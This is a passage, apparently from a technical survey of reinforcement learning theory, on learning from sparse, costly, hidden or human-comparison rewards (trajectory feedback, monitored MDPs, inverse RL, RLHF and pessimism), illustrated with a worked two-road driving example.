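samples to have them all within $e$ with probability $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, a billion candidates require only 6.6 times as many samples as one. But there are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign a reward of 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 states, and that many candidates require 189 times as many. The logarithm of $2^S$ is proportional to $S$, so the extra factor returns.

The setting with a limited list is called reward-agnostic exploration. If the number of candidates is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, the algorithm of Ridel and Cohen needs on the order of

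$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^4}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. The first term equals the lower bound for a single known reward. The second pays for finding a policy that explores well, and it becomes negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/(SH)$. The table works this out for 1,000 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Permitted loss $\varepsilon$, out of 10 | One known reward (lower bound) | Polynomial list of candidates | Every possible reward |
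|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2\times10^{8}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| 0.01 | $2\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ |
| 0.001 | $2\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ |
| 0.0001 | $2\times10^{14}$ | $4\times10^{14}$ | $2\times10^{17}$ |

According to these bounds, the list does not help an agent that may lose 1 per cent of the maximum return. At the strictest target in the table, it reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 500, out of a possible 1,000. The bound for the algorithm that Ridel and Cohen improve on has a second term of order $S^4A^4H^6/\varepsilon$, which, with the same numbers, dominates until $\varepsilon$ falls to about $10^{-13}$. The figures for the list are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer episodes at moderate accuracy.

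Jin and colleagues point out that an agent that has explored this thoroughly has also visited every important state and action often enough to learn the reward from samples. This holds only if the agent sees a reward at each visit.

### One score per episode

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2021) studies an agent that sees its states and actions but receives only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. For example, a passenger may be willing to rate a journey but not every second of it.

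Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ during episode $k$. The score $Y_k$ is then $\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ plus noise, which is a linear equation in the unknown rewards. The agent estimates them by regularised least squares:

$$\hat r_k=\arg\min_r\ \sum_{l=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{s,a}d_l(s,a)\,r(s,a)-Y_l\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)^2.$$

On the two roads, a fast journey that crashes after six rewarded steps scores 6, so $6r_{\text{fast}}+4r_{\text{crash}}=6$. Another that crashes after three scores 3, so $3r_{\text{fast}}+7r_{\text{crash}}=3$. Solving the two equations gives $r_{\text{fast}}=1$ and $r_{\text{crash}}=0$, though the agent has never seen either reward separately. If two states always occur in the same proportion, the equations can't determine their individual rewards, but the agent doesn't need them because no policy can change that proportion.

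When the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can choose the policy that maximizes estimated return plus a bonus for combinations of states that past episodes have covered poorly. Its regret over $K$ episodes is then of order $SAH\sqrt K$. With a reward at every step, the corresponding term is $\sqrt{SAHK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{SAH}$, or about 14 for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps.

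That policy is computationally intractable to find in general, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse Thompson sampling. The agent adds random noise to its reward estimates, with more noise where they are less certain, and plans as if the noisy estimates were correct. This needs only ordinary planning, but the regret bound rises to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$. If the agent also has to learn the transitions, it combines the sampled rewards with optimism about the next state, and the bound is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$.

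Later algorithms have better guarantees. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as $S\sqrt A$ instead of $S^2A^{3/2}$ when the transitions are unknown, even if the losses change arbitrarily between episodes. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), another algorithm comes close to the minimax rate for total scores in problems with finitely many states and actions.

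The agent can write down these equations only if it sees its own path. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that when the agent sees the total reward but not the states and actions behind it, worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the horizon. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that total rewards can also be exponentially less informative than step-by-step rewards when the agent has too many states to list and must generalise between them.

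### One yes or no per episode

A score still requires someone to assign a number to the whole episode. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. When a robot folds laundry, for example, it is easy to check whether the clothes are folded at the end but hard to assign a value to each arm movement.

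The paper describes a trajectory $\tau$ by $d$ features, $\phi(\tau)$, which might record each state and action the agent passed through at each step. The probability of success depends on an unknown weight vector $w$ through the logistic function:

$$P(y=1\mid\tau)=\mu\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big),\qquad \mu(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The agent estimates $w$ by fitting a logistic regression to the labels it has seen, with a penalty on large weights. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions, then plans with a bonus for its uncertainty about each estimate.

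Because $\mu$ is curved, the best action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose the last decision is between a safe action, which leaves the total $z=w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ unchanged, and a gamble that raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability. If $z$ is 3, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.95 and the gamble with probability 0.86. If $z$ is −3, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.14, so the agent should gamble. Two agents in the same state with the same time left may therefore need to act differently if their pasts differ, which is not the case when agents maximise a sum of rewards.

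Over $N$ episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,(d^3+B^{3/2})\right]\sqrt N,$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with $N$, up to logarithms. Here $B$ is a limit on the length of $w$, and $\kappa$, which is roughly $e^B$, measures how flat the logistic curve can become. When $z$ rises from 5 to 6, the probability of success rises only from 0.993 to 0.998, so the agent needs many labels to notice the improvement. At $B=10$, $\sqrt\kappa$ is about 148.

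The theorem shows that an agent can learn from so little feedback, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a full description of the trajectory has $d=200$ features. At $B=10$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound stays above $N$, the largest possible regret, until about $3\times10^{20}$ episodes. The planning step may also be infeasible, because the agent must search over policies that depend on the whole history. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for features that add up over steps and that the agent can explore in every direction, but its regret grows as $N^{2/3}$.

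*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into equal parts and gives feedback on each. With yes-or-no labels, regret falls exponentially as the number of parts increases, because a shorter part has a smaller total and stays on the steeper part of the curve. Dividing the episode makes little difference when the feedback is a summed score.

### Rewards at a price

The agent could also decide when observing its reward is worth the cost. In a clinical trial, learning how a patient responded may require an expensive test. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent incurs a query cost $c$ each time it chooses to see the reward for its current action. Unseen rewards still count towards its total, and regret includes the query costs.

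In a bandit problem, the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to distinguish two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$. Ordinarily, each pull of the worse arm loses $\Delta$, so finding the better arm costs about $1/\Delta$. With a query cost, each observation costs about $c$ however small the difference is, and the total is $c/\Delta^2$. An agent that never asks could lose $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds. The hardest case is where the two losses are equal, which gives

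$$n\Delta=\frac1\Delta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{regret}\sim n^{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\Delta=\frac{c}{\Delta^2}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{regret}\sim c^{1/3}n^{2/3}.$$

After a million rounds with $c=1$, these are about 1,000 and 10,000. Krueger and colleagues cite the same two rates, $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$, from the theory of partial monitoring, which studies problems where the agent doesn't always see its payoff.

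An optimistic agent never queries, and so never learns, because under any belief about the arms, pulling one without a query is better by $c$ than pulling it with a query. Valuing one observation at a time fails too, because a single result rarely changes which arm looks best. The agent has to value a whole series of queries. In the one-step version of the two roads, about 440 queries are enough to identify the better road with 95 per cent confidence. At $c=0.5$, they reduce the agent's total reward by 220. An agent that would otherwise choose at random then saves at least 0.09 per journey, so it needs about 2,400 more journeys to recover that loss.

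The best strategy is to query rewards for a while and then stop for good, because without new information the value of a query can only fall as the end approaches. Computing the exact stopping point takes time of order $n^{2K}$ for $K$ arms with 0-or-1 rewards, so Krueger and colleagues use a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many queries it would take to change which arm it ranks best, and stops when the cost of those queries exceeds a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now.

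In an MDP, the agent can observe the transitions without a query and use them to decide which rewards to query. It never needs to query the reward of a state that it can't avoid, such as the opening position in chess. In one of the test problems, a long corridor forks at the end, and only the two final states are worth a query. For such problems, the agent keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and queries each reward a number of times proportional to the number of episodes left and the estimated value of knowing that reward, divided by $c$. Krueger and colleagues prove no regret bound for this method. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) makes the agent's beliefs part of the state and searches for good sequences of queries. This approach is more principled but needs a lot of computation.

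### Rewards behind a monitor

Models with a fixed penalty for observing the reward also assume that the agent can always observe it. But the supervisor may be absent, or the instruments may cover only part of a building. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a second process, the monitor, which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent may be able to influence the monitor by pressing a button or fetching a device, possibly at a penalty. The monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. Hidden rewards still count, because the task is the same whether or not the agent sees them.

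Optimism fails here for a more practical reason than with query costs. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away. It sees a penalty for every step, but it sees what the coins are worth only after it has pressed a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins have the highest possible value, so it takes the nearer one. Without pressing the button, it sees no reward and has no reason to revise its estimate, so it keeps taking the nearer coin.

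*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also covers problems in which some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. These problems are called unsolvable, because the agent can't learn whether to seek or avoid a reward it never sees. The paper replaces the usual objective with finding a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

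In the two-road example, if the car's reward sensor breaks in a crash, the agent never sees the reward in Crash. The minimax rule assigns that reward 0, which happens to be correct. If the sensor fails only on the slow road, the rule assigns 0 to that road. The rule protects the agent against unseen harm, but here it makes the agent give up the slow road's unseen reward. The agent always drives fast, and at $q=0.1$ it loses 1.49 per journey.

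The algorithm estimates each reward as the usual average plus a bonus, but counts only visits on which the monitor showed the reward. If it has never seen a reward, it assumes the minimum. That alone would discourage the agent from looking for unseen rewards, so a second learner periodically takes over to seek them out. An action whose reward stays hidden after enough attempts keeps its pessimistic value.

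Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the minimax-optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Earlier guarantees held only in the limit of infinite experience, and only for solvable problems. The algorithm also learned faster than its predecessor across more than four dozen benchmark problems, and advance knowledge of how the monitor works made it faster still.

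An agent that knew the reward function could calculate every hidden reward itself and would need no monitor, but only if it could observe what state it was in.

### Rewards the agent can never perceive

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents whose reward depends on facts they don't directly perceive, much as someone who donates to a malaria charity may never see whether the money saved a life. The paper begins with a problem that no agent can learn.

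There are three states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where the reward is 1/2, and afterwards is always in either $s_+$, with reward 1, or $s_-$, with reward 0. The agent knows these rewards and has two actions, $a_+$ and $a_-$. In one possible world, $a_+$ always leads to $s_+$ and $a_-$ to $s_-$, and in the other the effects are swapped. The actions have the same effects in every state, so there are no traps and the agent can undo any mistake at the next step. However, it receives the same observation in every state.

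As in Heaven or Hell, the agent's expected losses in the two worlds have a fixed sum. Here the sum is 1 per step, so over $T$ steps its expected loss is at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds. Unlike in Heaven or Hell, where the agent learns which action was right once it is too late to change, the agent here never learns this, even though it could change its action at any step.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed, leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged but conceals the regret. In this problem, that value is always 1/2 if the two worlds are equally likely. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent's expected return is 50. The best policy for the substituted reward also earns 50, so the agent appears to have no regret, but an agent that knew which world it was in would earn 99.5.

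Kosoy restores learnability by restricting what the reward may depend on. Two situations are the same instrumental state if no sequence of actions could make the probabilities of the agent's observations differ between them. An instrumental reward function assigns a value to each instrumental state, and the value of a random mixture of states must equal the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the same instrumental state, so they must receive the same reward, which removes the problem.

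Equivalently, the assumption says that the agent can perform an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see every ball and still not know its reward until it has weighed a few. The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that shapes metal inside a closed box and can open a shutter to look, but opening the shutter sets off the machinery and ruins the work. The estimate then applies to the state in which the experiment began.

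For agents that see their state but, like the sorting robot, have to discover what it is worth, Kosoy proves a bound on the average regret per step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The longest expected duration of an experiment, $t_{\text{est}}$, must be finite. $\tau$ measures how much the agent's long-run prospects can differ between states, and it must also be finite, which excludes traps. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. Over an effective horizon of $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, total regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for an agent that is penalized for each observation.

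Learning the transitions contributes only a smaller term, which grows as $\sqrt T$. This reverses the usual argument for treating the reward as known, because here learning the reward contributes the main term. Kosoy cautions that the smaller term may still matter in practice, since realistic models can have exponentially many states.

The assumption also excludes some goals that people might reasonably give an agent. A bodyguard robot may have to sacrifice itself to save the person it protects. Afterwards it can't perform any experiment to find out whether that person survived, so an instrumental reward function doesn't seem able to express the goal.

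## Rewards inferred from human choices

When the intended reward exists only in people's heads, the agent has to infer it from what they do or say they prefer. This evidence differs in kind from a late or noisy measurement of the reward. Suppose a driver takes the slow road when $q=0.1$. She may dislike crashing, enjoy the scenery or believe that $q$ is 0.5. To infer a reward from her choice, the agent needs a model of how likely she is to make each choice under each possible reward. If that model is wrong, observing more choices doesn't correct it, just as taking more readings doesn't correct a faulty sensor.

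### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would make them optimal. At $q=0.1$, a journey on the fast road has on average 6.51 paid steps and 3.49 steps in Crash. If the driver knows this and maximises expected reward, her choice of the slow road implies that

$$10\,r_{\text{slow}}\ge 6.51\,r_{\text{fast}}+3.49\,r_{\text{crash}}.$$

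The true rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 satisfy this inequality, but so do three rewards of 0. If every action has zero reward, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward fits any demonstrations.

Algorithms need a further rule to choose among the rewards that fit. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, name two popular ones. The maximum margin rule, which they trace to Ng and Russell (2000), selects the reward that gives the demonstrated policy the largest advantage over the alternatives. This rule excludes the all-zero reward but can still select a poor one. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the largest margin on the two roads comes from assigning 1 to the slow road and 0 to everything else. An agent with that reward would drive slowly even if $q$ were 0.

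The maximum entropy rule assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In a version for single decisions, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^\star}$, where $Q^\star$ is the best expected return after that action. At $q=0.1$, a driver with the true rewards then takes the slow road on 82 per cent of journeys, because $Q^\star$ is 1.49 higher for that road. Under the all-zero reward, she would be equally likely to take either road, and ten slow journeys in a row would have a probability of about 0.001.

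Even unlimited demonstrations at $q=0.1$ determine only one number, the difference in value between the roads. If the learner also sees the driver in a second environment, with $q=0.01$, where she takes the fast road on 83 per cent of journeys, it has two equations for the three rewards. Their solution is 0.8, 1 and 0, up to a constant added to all three.

If the driver instead always takes the better road, her choices in the two environments give only inequalities that her reward must satisfy. With $r_{\text{fast}}$ fixed at 1 and $r_{\text{crash}}$ at 0, these inequalities place $r_{\text{slow}}$ between 0.651 and 0.956. A driver who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about her reward than one who never does, provided the learner knows how her mistakes depend on that reward.

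### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what remains unknown about a reward after infinite data. They compare the changes to a reward that don't affect the data with the changes that don't affect the result of the task. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that task.

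Multiplying every reward by a positive number is harmless, and so, less obviously, is potential shaping. Someone assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and pays the agent for increases in it:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

For example, a delivery robot might earn a bonus for each metre it moves towards its destination and lose the same amount for each metre it moves away. Adding up these gains and losses along a path cancels every intermediate potential. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The robot therefore can't gain extra reward by driving in circles, and its best policy stays the same whatever the transition probabilities are.

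This formula uses $s'$, the state the agent reaches. If the reward may depend only on the present state and action, the formula must instead use the expected value of $\Phi(s')$, which depends on the transition probabilities. The new reward is then equivalent to the old one only while those probabilities stay the same.

On the two roads, an alternative reward could give 0.651 for every step of a fast journey, including steps in Crash. At $q=0.1$ the fast road is worth 6.51 under both this reward and the true one, so no demonstration at $q=0.1$ can distinguish the two rewards. The alternative is the true reward after shaping, with a potential that depends on the step as well as the state. At $q=0.01$ the fast road is worth 9.56 under the true reward but still 6.51 under the alternative. An agent that uses the alternative takes the slow road and gets 1.56 less true reward per journey.

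| Change to the reward | Same transitions | New transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Add a constant to every step | Harmless if all episodes have the same length | Harmless on the same condition |
| Shape with the state actually reached | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shape with the expected next potential | Harmless | May change the best policy |

The condition on episode length matters. Suppose a crash ends the journey at once, and the learner subtracts 1 from every reward. The slow road is then worth −2 and the fast road 0, whatever $q$ is, because crashing early avoids further penalties.

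Larian, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of the problem with new transitions in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as distance to a goal or contact with lava. If a second environment allows differences between trajectories that were impossible in the first, some reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second. For instance, no journey on a fast road with $q=0$ contains a crash, so feedback could not reveal the reward for a crash.

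### Comparing journeys

Instead of demonstrating, people can look at two trajectories and say which they prefer. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, then

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}.$$

A fast journey without a crash scores 10 and a slow one scores 8, so people prefer the fast journey with probability 0.88. If the fast car crashes after five rewarded steps, its journey scores 5, and people prefer the slow journey with probability 0.95.

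The formula depends only on the difference between the two journeys' totals. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $10c$ to both totals and cancels, so comparisons can't be used to infer $c$. This ambiguity is harmless here because the best policy for 10-step journeys doesn't depend on $c$ either. If the journeys differ in length, the constant no longer cancels and can be inferred from comparisons. The scale of the rewards can be inferred in either case, because doubling every reward would raise the probability that people prefer the crash-free fast journey from 0.88 to 0.98.

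Comparisons also rule out the reward of 0.651 per step, which demonstrations at $q=0.1$ couldn't. Under that reward, people would choose a crash-free fast journey over a slow one only 18 per cent of the time. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations do. With only five queries in a small grid world, however, demonstrations left the fewest possible rewards, because each one implies that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison rules out only one ordering.

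People can also rank several options at once. The developers of the language model InstructGPT split each ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the reward estimated from such pairs converges to the true reward on the combinations of features that the data cover, but that fitting the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate in large samples.

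### From comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how an ordinary algorithm can learn from comparisons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) An interface between the algorithm and the raters stores one reference trajectory and every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the stored functions nearly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If they do, it returns that difference. Otherwise, raters compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of votes into a difference in reward by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. It then discards the functions that don't fit.

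The algorithm receives slightly inaccurate rewards, but the resulting loss in value is at most $2eH$. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with real rewards, up to a constant factor. The number of human answers it needs depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how hard the transitions are to learn. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) summarises the result as showing that RLHF has no higher sample complexity than standard reinforcement learning.

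"Samples" here means episodes, and human answers are a separate cost. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and comparisons of single steps, the requirements are of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{answers},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. Single rewards differ by at most 1, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.2. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, an agent that may lose 1 out of 10 needs about 20,000 episodes and a million answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. As the horizon grows, the episodes increase faster than the answers, just as transitions come to dominate sampled rewards. In this example, answers become the smaller number only when the horizon exceeds about 500 steps.

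Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories can require far more data. Totals may differ by up to 10, and at that difference the slope of the curve is only about 0.00005, which makes the factor $1/\alpha^2$ about 500 million. This is a worst case, since raters needn't compare a perfect journey with a disastrous one. It results from the same flattening of the curve that makes a single yes or no per episode so uninformative.

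Wang and colleagues also considered learning the whole reward function before training the agent, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Without good existing data, the learner would first need reward-free exploration, which is at least as hard as the original problem. Their interface avoids this step because the algorithm explores only enough to find a good policy.

### Estimated rewards and missing evidence

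The comparisons often come from a fixed record. Suppose that at $q=0.01$ someone records five slow and five fast journeys and asks people to compare them. With probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6, none of the fast journeys contains a crash. In that case, if enough people answer, the learner can establish that a fast step is worth 0.2 more than a slow one, but it has no evidence about Crash, and further ratings of the same journeys won't supply any. It takes about 30 fast journeys to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one crash.

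The learner still has to assign Crash some value. A common convention is to make the three rewards add up to zero and, among estimates that fit equally well, to choose the one with the smallest numbers. This gives 0.1 for fast, −0.1 for slow and 0 for Crash, which is equivalent to 1, 0.8 and 0.9 after adding 0.9 to each. Under this estimate, crashing is better than driving slowly. An agent that maximises the estimated reward (a greedy agent) will therefore take the fast road at any $q$. That is the right choice at $q=0.01$, but at $q=0.1$ it loses 1.49 per journey.

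A pessimistic agent gives each policy the lowest value consistent with the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is that Crash has reward 0 and the slow road has reward 0.8. The agent then correctly takes the slow road at $q=0.1$ and the fast road at $q=0.01$. But this result depends on the permitted range of rewards, as with the golden handcuffs. If Crash could have reward −100, the agent avoids the fast road even at $q=0.01$.

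Zhu and colleagues make this precise for rewards of the form $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists known features and $\theta$ their unknown weights. The learner estimates $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Let $x_\pi$ be the expected features of policy $\pi$ minus those of a reference. The pessimistic score is

$$\hat J(\pi)=x_\pi\cdot\hat\theta-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}x_\pi\big\|.$$

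Here $\Sigma$ summarises how the compared options differed in their features, $f$ is the width of the confidence region for the weights, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse defined. The penalty is large if the policy differs from the reference in ways that the compared options rarely differed from each other. The score needs a reference because comparisons determine only differences in reward, so an absolute lower bound on the reward would be meaningless.

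Compared with the slow journey, which is the reference, a fast journey at $q=0.1$ has 10 fewer slow steps, 6.51 more expected fast steps and 3.49 more expected Crash steps. The comparisons varied only the numbers of slow and fast steps, so they provide no evidence about Crash steps, which therefore incur a large penalty. At $q=0.01$, a fast journey has only 0.44 expected Crash steps, and the part of the penalty due to missing evidence is about an eighth as large.

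Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the record contains. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. They confirmed both results in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons. The pessimistic policy's guarantee requires only that the record cover the good policy, measured relative to the reference, even if the record contains little information about everything else. The greedy agent would need accurate estimates for every action it might mistakenly prefer.

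For a neural network, the exact pessimistic score may be impossible to compute. Developers of language models instead penalise the trained model for moving far from the original model. The comparisons cover the original model's typical responses. Zhu and colleagues offer their theorem as a justification for this penalty, although the theorem applies to a simpler model with fixed features.

The experiments by Larian and colleagues show a similar gap in coverage. In grid worlds with lava, randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, and many comparisons therefore gave no information about the largest penalty. Emergency stops, where a person halts the agent, worked better because people used them just before the agent entered the lava. The paper's teaching algorithm first selects environments and then selects queries, so that together they cover every constraint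 available in training. It achieved zero or near-zero regret on new layouts, whereas teaching with random queries left substantial regret in most cases. However, the simulated teacher made no mistakes and already knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know in advance that lava matters couldn't choose queries this way.

### Wrong models of the chooser

The interface of Wang and colleagues needs the correct curve from reward differences to choice probabilities. They show why with three outcomes, such as arriving early, on time and late. People prefer early to on time with probability 0.7, on time to late with probability 0.8, and early to late with probability 0.903. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a different curve fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

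Suppose the agent can either arrive on time for certain or take a gamble that makes it early with probability 0.61 and late with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so the best choice depends on the curve. The published proof swaps the two probabilities, which makes both sets favour arriving on time. The loss from choosing wrongly is small here, but no number of comparisons between these outcomes would correct the mistake.

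The problem is worse if people always choose the better option, because their answers then show the order of the three outcomes but not the distances between them. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit as well as 1, 0 and −0.5, yet an even gamble between early and late is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second. Comparisons with intermediate outcomes would help determine the distances. If a rater prefers a slow journey to a fast one that crashes after seven paid steps, but not to one that crashes after nine, the slow journey must be worth between 0.7 and 0.9 per step.

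The learner must also know what people are comparing. Suppose raters at $q=0.1$ compare a single fast step with a single slow one, taking the risk of a later crash into account. They prefer the slow step because its expected return is higher by 1.49. A learner that treats their answers as judgements of immediate reward concludes that the reward for a slow step is 1.49 higher, and it will drive slowly even at $q=0$. Zhu and colleagues can estimate $Q^\star$ from such comparisons but leave open how to add pessimism when coverage is poor. False beliefs cause similar errors. A driver who thinks that $q$ is 0.1 when it is 0.01 drives slowly to avoid a crash, but a learner that assumes she knows the true risk will infer that she dislikes speed.

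No reward function fits preferences that form a cycle, and people may prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that found such cycles, and they replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a possibly random policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time. If each preference in the cycle is equally strong, the winner picks each option a third of the time. The agent can learn this policy by playing against a copy of itself, with the raters' preferences as the payoff.

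The von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest expected return, even when a reward function exists. At $q=0.06$, the slow road returns 8 and the fast road averages 7.69. But most fast journeys end well, and under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer a random fast journey to a slow one 57 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner therefore takes the fast road. The result of a majority vote depends on how often one journey beats another, and little on how bad the worst journeys are.

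### Raters with hidden states

A rater's answer may also depend on something the agent can't observe, such as mood. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this with an internal state that changes over the episode and affects the reward. For example, a passenger who has just had a near miss may enjoy fast driving less than she did five minutes earlier, even at the same position and speed. A policy that considers only the car's present state can't adapt to this, and Kausik and colleagues prove that the regret of such policies can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

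An agent could treat its whole history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Kausik and colleagues' algorithms avoid part of this problem because the physical transitions still depend only on the present state and action. The reward is harder to learn. They observe that most work on MDPs assumes known rewards, and call learning them "truly non-trivial" in this setting. The usual argument that learning rewards adds only a lower-order term fails because there may be exponentially many combinations of history and internal state, each with its own reward.

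Feedback during the episode can make a large difference. One example is a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit if all earlier digits were also correct. With six digits and ten options for each, someone who reliably hears every click needs at most 60 attempts, while someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need a million. The guarantees assume that the internal state follows from the history by a fixed rule from a known class, which is a strong assumption if that state is a mood.

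If people use the system while it learns, both policies in each comparison should be good, so Kausik and colleagues count the loss from both. They show that an agent can't just treat the rater's preference as a reward and maximise it, because the surest way to get a strong preference is to pair a good policy with a terrible one. Instead, their method considers only policies that might still be optimal and compares the pair whose difference is most uncertain.

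### Learning safety rules from drivers with different aims

Drivers have different destinations and tastes but share many safety rules. Lindner and colleagues ask whether an agent can learn the shared rules without knowing each driver's reward. They model the rules as limits on expected cost, as in a constrained MDP.

Inverse reinforcement learning is unreliable here because the best policy under a limit may have to be random. At $q=0.01$, a fast journey has a 9.6 per cent chance of a crash, so under a 5 per cent limit the best policy takes the fast road on about 52 per cent of journeys. A single reward function can make this mixture optimal only if it gives both roads the same expected reward. But then always driving fast is also optimal, which breaks the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an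 unsafe optimal policy.

Their method, CoCoRL, works because a mixture of safe policies is also safe. It records the average features of each demonstrated policy and allows the agent any policy whose features are a weighted average of these. If one driver always takes the slow road and another takes the fast road on 40 per cent of journeys, an agent with a passenger in a hurry may drive fast up to 40 per cent of the time. It may not drive fast 52 per cent of the time, because the demonstrations don't show that this is allowed. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe from the same evidence. As more drivers demonstrate policies that are optimal for their own aims, the set grows until the agent does as well as it would if it knew the limits.

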